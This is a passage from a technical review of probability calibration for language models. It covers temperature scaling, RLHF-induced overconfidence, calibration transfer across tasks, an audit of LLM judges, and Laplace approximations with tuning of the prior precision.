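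Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the familiar temperature setting for generating text, but as Mattei and Loureiro point out, users adjust the sampling temperature by hand, without labels, to control variety. The two temperatures interfere when the model writes whole answers, because changing the temperature changes which answers it writes. They needn't interfere on multiple-choice questions, where a program can compute the confidence at one temperature and still return the top option.

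Scaling each token's distribution is also different from scaling the distribution over complete answers. Suppose an answer begins with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and A has two equally likely continuations while B has one. The three complete answers then have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. At a very low temperature, token-by-token sampling almost always begins with A, although the most likely complete answer begins with B.

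### Why post-training makes models overconfident

Base models learn by minimising the NLL of the next token, which is a proper score. Developers then post-train them to give answers that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards good answers. Suppose that, for a type of question, the right answer is A 70% of the time and B the other 30%. A model that answers in those proportions is right 58% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 70% of the time. The expected reward for right answers is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 1, whereas the expected NLL is lowest at 0.7.

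Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model's distribution $p_0$, the best new distribution is

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the expected reward for answer $y$. Take a two-option question, a calibrated base model that gives its preferred answer a probability $p$, and a reward of 1 for being right. The log-odds $z$ then become

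$$z + \frac{2p-1}{\beta} \approx z\left(1 + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right) \quad \text{for small } z.$$

On hard questions, this reward training multiplies the log-odds by a nearly constant factor, and a temperature equal to that factor reverses it. On easy questions the factor is smaller. With $\beta = 1/3$:

| Base model's confidence | After reward training | Temperature that restores it |
|---|---|---|
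| 55% | 62% | 2.49 |
| 70% | 89% | 2.42 |
| 95% | 99.6% | 1.92 |
| 99% | 99.95% | 1.64 |

Real rewards reflect what raters like as well as what is correct, so the distortion is likely to be less regular. Still, the calculation fits the results of Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whose RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three separate evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct. Even in the idealised case, the best temperature depends on the questions. A temperature of 2.42, fitted on questions with 70% accuracy, would give 91% confidence on questions with 95% accuracy.

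### What newer models need

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B after successive stages of post-training, using questions from medical entrance exams. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the ECE was 14.9%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised it to 25.1%. Reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems then barely changed it, leaving it at 25.2%.

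The pattern also holds when calibration is measured on the meaning of answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-training could break this calibration. On mathematics problems, base models were calibrated when they answered directly but miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step first. A temperature fitted to a model's direct answers may therefore be wrong when the model reasons through the same questions. The wording of a question may matter too, since *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base version.

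Luo and colleagues use the base model's probabilities in place of labels. They choose the temperature at which the post-trained model's probabilities best match the base model's on unlabelled questions, using only questions on which both models pick the same option. Including the other questions makes the temperature too high. When the models disagree on a two-option question, the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below one half, so the closest match is an infinite temperature. But post-training usually improves accuracy, so the post-trained model's answer is often right.

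They tested the method on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, with a separate temperature for each subject. These are the average ECEs:

| Model | No scaling | Fitted to labels | Fitted to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9% | 8.4% | 7.8% |

Matching the labelled fit is a modest result, because each subject has only a small labelled validation set. The remaining errors are also very noisy. On a subject with 200 test questions, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly over eight bins would still have a measured ECE of about 6%. The improvement over no scaling is clear, but the differences between the two fits mean little.

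The method also works if the base model comes from another family. With Gemma-3-12B's base version as the reference, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE on the medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method assumes that the base model is calibrated on the new task, which can't be confirmed without labelled data.

### Carrying a temperature to another task

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, tested transfer directly. For each multiple-choice task, they fitted one temperature on all the other tasks in the benchmark and applied it to the one left out. They compared this with no scaling, with the oracle temperature, and with a temperature predicted by their own method, also called Thermometer. BIG-bench is a varied collection of language tasks, and MRQA has free-form questions, which they scored by asking the model whether its answer was correct. For MRQA they fitted on six datasets and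 tested on six others. The table gives average ECEs:

| Model and benchmark | No scaling | Temperature from other tasks | Thermometer | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 26.0% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 23.3% | 8.7% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 12.7% | 7.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 18.1% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
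| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 19.2% | 12.1% | 7.8% | 4.3% |

The borrowed temperature removed much of the error in every row, and it did even better on NLL. For LLaMA-2-Chat on MMLU, the average NLL was 1.76 without scaling, 1.25 with the borrowed temperature and 1.21 with the oracle, so the borrowed temperature achieved about 91% of the possible improvement.

Transfer is much less reliable when the format changes as well as the subject. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, took four preference-trained models, fitted a temperature on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and used it on multiple-choice questions. They also fitted a temperature on multiple-choice questions, with a test set of a slightly different size:

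| Model | No scaling | Fitted on Alpaca | Fitted on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 25.1% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

The Alpaca temperature made two of the four models worse. On OLMo it worked almost as well as the matched one.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a temperature for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4. It reduced the ECE on MMLU only from 29.8% to 27.0%. For the same model, Shen and colleagues fitted a temperature on other MMLU subjects, which reduced the ECE from 26.0% to 11.9%. The two papers average the ECE differently, but that can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Temperatures fitted on other exam subjects seem to transfer to a new subject better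 than those fitted on ordinary chat text. Many tokens in chat text are grammatical words and routine phrases, and the fit depends on them as much as on the few tokens that carry a fact.

Jin and colleagues conclude that calibration should be part of training. Their method fine-tunes the model while adjusting scale and offset parameters to raise the entropy of its predictions. When trained on Alpaca, it lowered the multiple-choice ECE of all four models, to between 3.8% and 10.5%. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs. If labelled questions in the right format are available, an ordinary temperature was better calibrated on all four models and didn't affect accuracy. (Laplace approximations for fine-tuned models, which add weight uncertainty, are another alternative.)

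### Predicting a temperature for a new task

Thermometer is a small network that maps the language model's internal representation of a prompt to a number. A task's temperature is the average of these numbers over its unlabelled prompts. Shen and colleagues train the network on many labelled tasks at once, minimising the NLL at the predicted temperatures, with a weak prior that favours values near 1. The network learns which kinds of prompt needed higher temperatures in training, so it depends on the new task resembling some of the training tasks.

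Thermometer improved on the borrowed temperature in four of the five rows in the table above, but not for LLaMA-2-Chat on BIG-bench. On MMLU, it also beat a temperature fitted on the task's own labels when there were fewer than about 30 labels. A Thermometer trained on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so a developer could train it on the smallest model in a family.

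Thermometer needs the model's internal representations, which commercial providers don't usually offer. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, avoid this with CalibFormer, which needs only output probabilities and a few labelled examples in the prompt. Users often include such examples anyway, to show the model what to do. CalibFormer treats them as a small validation set:

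1. The language model predicts the label of each example from the examples before it.
2. CalibFormer receives the model's two highest probabilities at each position, and how well the previous prediction turned out.
3. From this record it estimates the probability that the model's answer to the new question is right.
4. A search finds the temperature at which the top class has that probability.

Predicting the confidence first worked much better than predicting a temperature directly. However, step 4 has no solution if the estimated confidence is below $1/K$.

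Dhar and colleagues trained a single CalibFormer on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on eight other tasks with four other models. It reduced average ECE by 41% to 73%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is available only through an interface that returns token probabilities, ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5%. CalibFormer also consistently outperformed a temperature fitted to the same examples in the prompt. The tasks so far are all classification tasks with a fixed list of labels.

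### A temperature for every token

Xie and colleagues go further and predict a separate temperature for each token. Their method, adaptive temperature scaling, adds one layer that reads the model's hidden states. They trained it on the same chat data as their single temperature and tested it on MMLU and two sets of free-form questions. For LLaMA-2-Chat 7B the ECEs were:

| Test data | No scaling | Single temperature | Temperature per token |
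|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.8% | 27.0% | 12.5% |
| TriviaQA | 22.1% | 18.7% | 6.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 49.2% | 19.7% |

The two methods differ in their losses as well as their flexibility, so this result is weaker evidence for flexibility than it looks. The single temperature is fitted by minimising the NLL. The adaptive layer's loss uses the NLL only where the model's top token is right, and elsewhere pulls the probabilities towards a uniform distribution. When Xie and colleagues trained the adaptive layer with the ordinary NLL, its ECE on MMLU was 22.6%. So on MMLU the flexibility accounts for about 4 points of the gain and the loss for about 10. The adaptive layer's loss also has a weight that controls how strongly it lowers confidence, and Xie and colleagues used results on MMLU and TriviaQA to help choose it.

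Lamb and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when calibration is measured on the meaning of answers. On short-answer questions, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, a single fitted temperature gave better calibration than per-token temperatures or the fixed sampling temperatures from earlier work. They argue that a per-token layer can lower its loss by fitting filler words, whereas a single temperature has to suit the whole sequence. But they fitted a new temperature for each dataset, so their result doesn't show that one temperature suits many tasks.

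*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) also found no advantage from trained per-token temperatures, this time in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. A closer match between the two models' distributions saves time. The layers trained to set per-token temperatures did about as well as a single temperature or slightly worse, although choosing the best temperature for each token in hindsight would have helped a lot. Some of that improvement may be out of reach, because hindsight uses information that no predictor has in advance.

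### When token probabilities are hidden

Many commercial interfaces return few or no token probabilities. Users can instead sample several answers and count how often they agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Counting requires repeated queries, and ten samples can only give multiples of 10%. Asking for a number requires fewer queries, but the stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Gemma-3-12B's stated confidence had an ECE of 25.5%, against 23.7% for its unscaled token probabilities.

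A stated score $s$ can still have a temperature. The user converts it to log-odds, divides by $T$ and converts back:

$$s_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

Models often state a confidence of exactly 0 or 1, which has infinite log-odds, so the user must clip those scores to slightly less extreme values before applying a temperature. If 1 is clipped to 0.999999, a temperature of 5 reduces it to 0.94, but if 1 is clipped to 0.999, the same temperature reduces it to 0.80. A temperature fitted to stated scores can therefore be reused only with the same clipping rule.

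### The audit of language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab used such scores in their September 2026 audit of judges, language models that grade other models' answers. The judges saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and stated how correct the candidate was from 0 to 1. The questions covered eight domains: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes/no questions, summaries, code, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning. Each domain had 40 questions, which they split into 24 and 16. Eight judges and every ordered pair of different domains gave 448 transfers. Further judges and a second answer-writing model brought the total to 1,176.

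For each transfer, they fitted a correction on 24 answers from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. They also fitted corrections on the other 16 answers from the test domain. The table shows averages over the 448 main transfers. The Brier score here is the squared error of the single stated probability, which is half the two-class sum defined earlier.

| Correction | Fitted on | Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
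|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | 39.3% | – |
| Temperature | One other domain | 0.267 | 28.1% | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | 0.362 | 37.1% | 34% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 27.1% | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from test domain | 0.243 | 25.4% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from test domain | 0.278 | 25.7% | 12% |

A borrowed temperature usually helped, and sixteen labels from the right domain helped slightly more and did harm less often. However, the comparison makes all of them look better than they are, because a judge that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25. Most of the improvement comes from softening unjustified extreme scores, and the softened scores are barely more informative than a constant 0.5.

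Platt scaling transferred worse, probably because it has an intercept, which temperature scaling lacks. The intercept reflects the share of correct answers in the old domain. In a fifth of the fits, the slope was almost zero, so Platt scaling gave every answer nearly the same score, close to that share.

Stronger judges had less to gain from correction. For four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the uncorrected Brier score was 0.299, and borrowed Platt scaling made 55% of transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge, had an uncorrected score of 0.232. Borrowed Platt scaling raised this score by 0.052, and Platt scaling fitted on sixteen local labels lowered it by the same amount.

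The difference in accuracy between two domains does not reliably predict whether a correction will transfer. The earlier counterexample shows that the same difference can accompany perfect calibration or a large error. The weak correlation reported there, 0.25, fell to 0.09 when the second model wrote the answers. Using the same labels to measure both the accuracy difference and the outcome, an easy mistake in such a study, would have inflated the 0.25 to 0.44.

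Afrin and Shihab also turned their lower bound on calibration error into a test that rejects a correction when the bound shows that its error exceeds a tolerance. On the real data, which had sixteen labels per domain, the test rejected no corrections. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded a tolerance of 0.10. Passing the test doesn't show that a correction is safe. The only predictor that held up with both answer-writing models was the judge's uncorrected Brier score on sixteen labelled answers from the new domain. Anyone who has those labels can use them to fit the temperature instead.

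Each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so individual results are noisy. Both models that wrote the answers were small. One judge failed to state a readable score 21% of the time, and the overall failure rate varied from 2% to 11% when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning.

Better probabilities sometimes led to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab considered a system that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains at a fixed cost. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 0.5, which cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling would have left those decisions unchanged, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

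## How a prior precision is tuned after training

A single temperature softens every prediction by the same factor, regardless of how many similar examples were in the training data. A Laplace approximation softens a prediction more when the training data leave more uncertainty about the weights that determine it. Like temperature scaling, it has one number to tune after training, the prior precision $\lambda$, which practitioners often tune on validation data.

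### From trained weights to a distribution over weights

Developers usually train a network by minimising its summed NLL plus a weight-decay penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

The penalty has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that, before any data arrive, each of the $D$ weights has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The log-density of the whole weight vector is then $-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ plus a constant, so weight decay is minus the log of this prior. By Bayes' rule, $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$ is proportional to the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, and the trained weights $\hat\theta$ are at its peak. (Most software averages the NLL over the examples instead of summing it. A weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005 with 50,000 examples then corresponds to $\lambda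 = 25$.)

Ordinary training keeps only the peak. The Laplace approximation also estimates how wide the posterior is. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, set out the steps:

1. Train the network as usual to get $\hat\theta$.
2. Compute $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the summed NLL at $\hat\theta$. It measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move in each direction.
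3. Place a Gaussian over the weights, with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma = (H + \lambda I)^{-1}$.
4. Predict by averaging the network's probabilities over this Gaussian.

The third step comes from a second-order expansion. The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ is zero at $\hat\theta$, so close to it

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top (H + \lambda I)(\theta - \hat\theta),$$

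and $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ has the shape of a Gaussian. No step changes the trained weights, so the method works even on a network downloaded from someone else.

For a network with millions of weights, $H$ is too large to store. Kronecker factoring shrinks it by ignoring interactions between weights in different layers and approximating each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. The last-layer version treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain and keeps the rest fixed.

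In a direction with curvature $h$, the variance of the weights is $1/(h + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision. If $h = 100$, lowering $\lambda$ from 25 to 1 changes the variance only from 0.008 to 0.010. If $h = 0.1$, the same change raises it from 0.04 to 0.91. The prior precision therefore matters most in directions that the training data constrain least.

### Why λ changes after training

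Strictly, weight decay already fixes $\lambda$, but *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) notes that practitioners commonly re-tune it. One reason is that developers choose weight decay for accuracy or ease of training, and a value that suits those purposes may not give good uncertainty estimates. The approximations to $H$ also distort the variance, and a different $\lambda$ can partly offset this. Finally, some networks are trained without weight decay, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ and an infinite variance in every flat direction.

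*Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning* (2024) objects that re-tuning "technically invalidates" the approximation, since the trained weights are no longer at the peak of the posterior. For example, suppose the unpenalised loss for a single weight has its minimum at 1 with curvature 100. Training with $\lambda = 25$ puts the weight at $100/125 = 0.80$. With $\lambda = 1$, the peak would be at 0.99 and the posterior's standard deviation would be 0.10. Re-tuning to 1 without retraining gives a Gaussian of the right width, but it is still centred at 0.80, almost two standard deviations below the peak.

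Daxberger and colleagues treat training and fitting the Gaussian as two independent steps, so users can choose a different $\lambda$ for the second. In this view $\lambda$ only controls the amount of uncertainty, and the quality of the predictions justifies its value. The objecting paper's results, reported with and without re-tuning, support this in practice. The Laplace methods needed re-tuning to do well, while the paper's own method, which converts the network into a Gaussian process, did well without it.

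### A temperature for each input

For a two-class model, the averaging in the fourth step has a simple approximate formula. Let $z$ be the trained network's logit for input $x$, and let $J(x)$ be the gradient of that logit with respect to the weights. If the logit changes linearly with the weights near $\hat\theta$, the Gaussian over weights becomes a Gaussian over logits, with mean $z$ and variance

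$$v(x) = J(x)^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} J(x).$$

In the last-layer version the linearity is exact, and $J(x)$ is just the vector of features that enter the final layer.

The predicted probability is the average of $\sigma(u)$ over logits $u$ from this distribution. That integral has no closed form, but $\sigma(u)$ closely resembles $\Phi(au)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The two curves have the same slope at zero if $a/\sqrt{2\pi} = 1/4$, so $a^2 = \pi/8$. Now $\Phi(au)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable $\varepsilon$ is less than $au$. Averaged over $u$, it becomes the probability that $\varepsilon - au$ is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean $-az$ and variance $1 + a^2 v$, so the probability is

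$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{az}{\sqrt{1 + a^2 v}}\right).$$

Converting $\Phi$ back to $\sigma$ gives the probit approximation:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v(x)}}\right)$$

The square root is a temperature that varies with the input. Lowering $\lambda$ raises $v(x)$, which raises the temperature for every input, though not by the same amount.

Suppose the final layer has two features. The first was active on many training examples, and its weight has a curvature of 100. The second was rarely active, and its weight has a curvature of 0.1. A familiar input has features $(2, 0)$, and an unusual one has $(0, 2)$. Both inputs have a logit of 4, which corresponds to a confidence of 98.2% before averaging.

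| $\lambda$ | Familiar input: temperature | Confidence | Unusual input: temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 98.1% | 2.98 | 79.3% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 98.1% | 1.56 | 92.9% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 98.2% | 1.07 | 97.6% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 98.2% | 1.01 | 98.1% |

A single temperature could not separate the two inputs, because their logits are the same. But if the model is right on only 90% of the familiar inputs, calibrating its predictions on them requires a temperature of 1.82, and no value of $\lambda$ raises their effective temperature above 1.01. In practice the curvature is often lower, so $\lambda$ has more influence. In a two-class model, each training example adds to the curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at a confidence of 90% but only 0.0001 at 99.99%. A network that is extremely confident on its training data therefore has low curvature.

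The temperature also can't fall below 1, so a Laplace approximation can't correct underconfidence in networks such as the newer ImageNet classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested. With more than two classes, the usual extension divides each class's logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is that logit's variance, which can change the predicted class. For example, logits of 2.0 and 1.8 with variances of 4 and 0 become 1.25 and 1.8.

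### The validation objective

The commonest way to choose $\lambda$ is to maximise the log-probability that the averaged predictions give to the validation labels:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda}\sum_{n \in \text{val}} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \mathcal{D}, \lambda)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, which enter through $\hat\theta$ and $H$. Apart from the averaging, this is the same criterion used to fit a temperature, which is to minimize validation NLL. Daxberger and colleagues credit this method to a 2018 paper by Ritter, Botev and Barber, *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, which also introduced Kronecker factoring to the Laplace approximation.

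In the example above, suppose the model is right on 98% of the familiar validation inputs and 90% of the unusual ones. Predictions on the unusual inputs are calibrated at a temperature of 1.82, which requires a variance of 5.9, so $\lambda = 4/5.9 - 0.1 \approx 0.58$. The familiar inputs barely affect the choice of $\lambda$. If the validation set contains no unusual inputs, its NLL is almost the same at $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, even though the model's confidence on an unusual input is 79% at the first value and 98% at the second.

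The NLL is convex in the inverse temperature, but it need not have a single minimum in $\lambda$, because different inputs respond to $\lambda$ over different ranges. Most practitioners therefore search a grid of values spaced evenly on a log scale, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. They compute $H$ only once and recompute the covariance and the predictions for each candidate. In `laplace`, the software library that Daxberger and colleagues released, the procedure is:

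1. Load a trained network, and choose which weights to treat as uncertain and how to approximate $H$.
2. Call `fit` with the training data to compute the curvature.
3. Call `optimize_prior_precision` with the cross-validation option (`'CV'`) and the validation data. Despite the name, this scores each $\lambda$ on one held-out set.
4. Predict new inputs with the probit approximation.

Their printed example uses all the weights and a diagonal $H$, which ignores every correlation between weights. They advise against the diagonal version because it did much worse than Kronecker factoring in their experiments. When they applied the method after training, the last-layer version usually beat the all-weights version because it underfitted less.

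### Tuning λ by gradient in Laplace-LoRA

Searching a fine grid of prior precisions takes a lot of compute for a large language model. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients instead. Its method, Laplace-LoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices to some of its frozen weight matrices. For LLaMA2-7B this leaves about 6 million trainable weights, and the method fits a Gaussian over only these. The fine-tuning used no weight decay that could supply the prior precision, so it had to be set separately.

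They tune $\lambda$ as follows:

1. Store the fine-tuned model's logits $\mathbf{z}$ for the validation questions, the gradients $J$ of those logits with respect to the LoRA weights, and the Fisher information $F$, which stands in for $H$.
2. Pick four validation questions at random.
3. For each, compute the covariance of the logits, $\Lambda = J^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-1} J$, and factor it as $\Lambda = LL^\top$.
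4. Draw standard Gaussian noise $\xi$, form the logits $\mathbf{z} + L\xi$, and average the resulting softmax probabilities over the draws.
5. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answers with respect to $\lambda$, and move $\lambda$ by 0.1 times that gradient.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 1,000 updates.

The gradient exists because $\lambda$ enters only through $L$, which varies smoothly with it, and the noise doesn't depend on $\lambda$. The averaging in step 4 must come before the logarithm. The log of a softmax probability is a concave function of the logits, so noise always lowers its average. Taking the log of each draw's probability before averaging would therefore push $\lambda$ towards infinity.

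Yang and colleagues held out 20% of the training questions to tune either $\lambda$ or a temperature. They took the model from the point in fine-tuning with the best validation accuracy. These are the test NLLs on six question-answering tasks:

| Task | No correction | Temperature | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
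| WinoGrande, medium | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The full version had the lowest NLL on all six tasks and a lower ECE than temperature scaling on five. Its NLL was only 0.01 to 0.05 lower than that of temperature scaling, which gave nearly all of the improvement on most tasks. The extra memory was about 1% to 5% of what fine-tuning needs. Yang and colleagues averaged over random draws because the probit formula, which ignores correlations between logits, sometimes did worse on these models.

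### Choosing λ without validation data

Bayesian statistics offers a different criterion, the marginal likelihood. It is the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights that the prior could generate. The quadratic expansion turns the integral into a Gaussian one, which gives

$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \lambda) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat\theta\|^2 + \frac{D}{2}\log\lambda - \frac{1}{2}\log\det(H + \lambda I)$$

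The first term measures the fit to the training data, which doesn't depend on $\lambda$ once training is over. The second favours a small $\lambda$ if the weights are large. The last two compare the width of the posterior with that of the prior. They favour a large $\lambda$, because a broad prior spreads its probability over many weights that fit the data badly.

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

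$$\lambda\,\|\hat\theta\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda},$$

where the $h_i$ are the curvatures along the principal directions of $H$. Each term on the right is close to 1 if the data determine that direction well and close to 0 if they don't, so the sum roughly counts the directions that the data determine. If there are 1,000 of them and the squared weights add up to 50, then $\lambda \approx 20$. The calculation makes no predictions on held-out data. It depends only on the size of the weights and the curvature of the loss.

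This allows all the labelled data to go into training, which matters when there are few. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a method that stores the curvatures once, so each later update of $\lambda$ takes little compute, and that can fit a separate $\lambda$ for every layer. Developers can also update $\lambda$ repeatedly during training so that the final weights and the Gaussian share the same prior, which answers the objection about the mismatched peak. Daxberger and colleagues found this online version reliable only when it covered all the weights. On CIFAR-10, it matched tuning after training with augmented training images and could do better without augmentation.

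They call the marginal likelihood the more principled choice, and it is the default in their library, where it tunes a last-layer approximation after training. Yang and colleagues tested it too, in a separate set of runs that trained on all the data and stopped after 5,000 steps:

| Task | No correction | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
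| WinoGrande, medium | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

With all the LoRA weights, tuning $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood did about as well as tuning it on validation data. With only the last layer on the medium WinoGrande set, the marginal likelihood lowered the NLL from 1.51 to just 1.45, whereas validation tuning lowered it from 2.43 to 0.56. The two sets of runs used different training data and stopping points, but these can hardly explain so large a difference. Most likely the marginal likelihood gave a $\lambda$ so high that the averaging had almost no effect, and nothing in its formula would reveal the remaining overconfidence.

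### Marginal likelihood and generalisation

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that the criterion measures the wrong thing for this purpose. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the prior would have generated the training data. A user wants to know how well the posterior, which has already learned from those data, will predict new ones. The chain rule shows the difference:

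$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\mathcal{D}_i \mid \mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_{i-1})$$

The early factors measure how well the model predicts from almost no data. A model with a broad prior does badly on them even if it learns quickly.

Suppose a model estimates one quantity from 100 measurements that average 3 and have a noise variance of 1. A prior with variance 9 gives an estimate of 2.997, and a prior with variance 1,000,000 gives 3.000. Their predictions are practically the same, but the marginal likelihood is about 200 times higher for the first. Choosing the first prior does no harm here. Lotfi and colleagues show that in other cases the marginal likelihood can be higher for the prior that predicts worse, and that tuning with it can cause underfitting or overfitting. They conclude that the Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood is poorly suited to tuning settings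 in modern deep networks.

They still consider the marginal likelihood the right tool for comparing fixed hypotheses, and they note that it has become the standard way to tune Gaussian processes, where it works much better than ordinary cross-validation. As a partial remedy, they propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early factors and scores the rest of the training data given the first part. In their experiments, it tracked generalisation better than the marginal likelihood did. It is also more like the validation objective, since both score predictions from a model that has already seen data.

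### The same network with a different λ

The marginal likelihood can also select different values of $\lambda$ for two networks that compute exactly the same function, which is a problem even for a user who accepts it in principle. Many networks use the activation function $\text{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit of such a network by $\alpha > 0$ and dividing all the weights out of it by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged, but Pal and Rai (2026) show in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that it changes the $\lambda$ that the marginal likelihood selects.

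Their smallest example is a regression model with one hidden unit, $f(x) = c\,\text{ReLU}(ax)$, with positive weights, positive inputs and a known noise variance $s^2$. Let $\kappa = \sum_n x_n^2 / s^2$, which measures how informative the data are, and let $q = (\alpha a)^2 + (c/\alpha)^2$, the squared size of the weights after rescaling. The curvature is $\kappa q$ in one direction and zero in the other. The condition for the best $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda(\kappa q + \lambda) = \kappa$, so

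$$\lambda^* = \frac{-\kappa q + \sqrt{\kappa^2 q^2 + 4\kappa}}{2}$$

The variance of the model's output at $x$ works out as $x^2/(\kappa + \lambda/q)$. With $a = c = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$:

| $\alpha$ | $q$ | Selected $\lambda$ | Output variance at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.414 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 9.11 | 0.108 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 100.01 | 0.010 | 1.00 |

All three rows describe the same function, yet $\lambda$ varies by a factor of about 40 and the variance by 21%. The effect on predictions shrinks with more data. At $\kappa = 100$, $\lambda$ still falls by a factor of 50, but the variance changes by only 0.25%.

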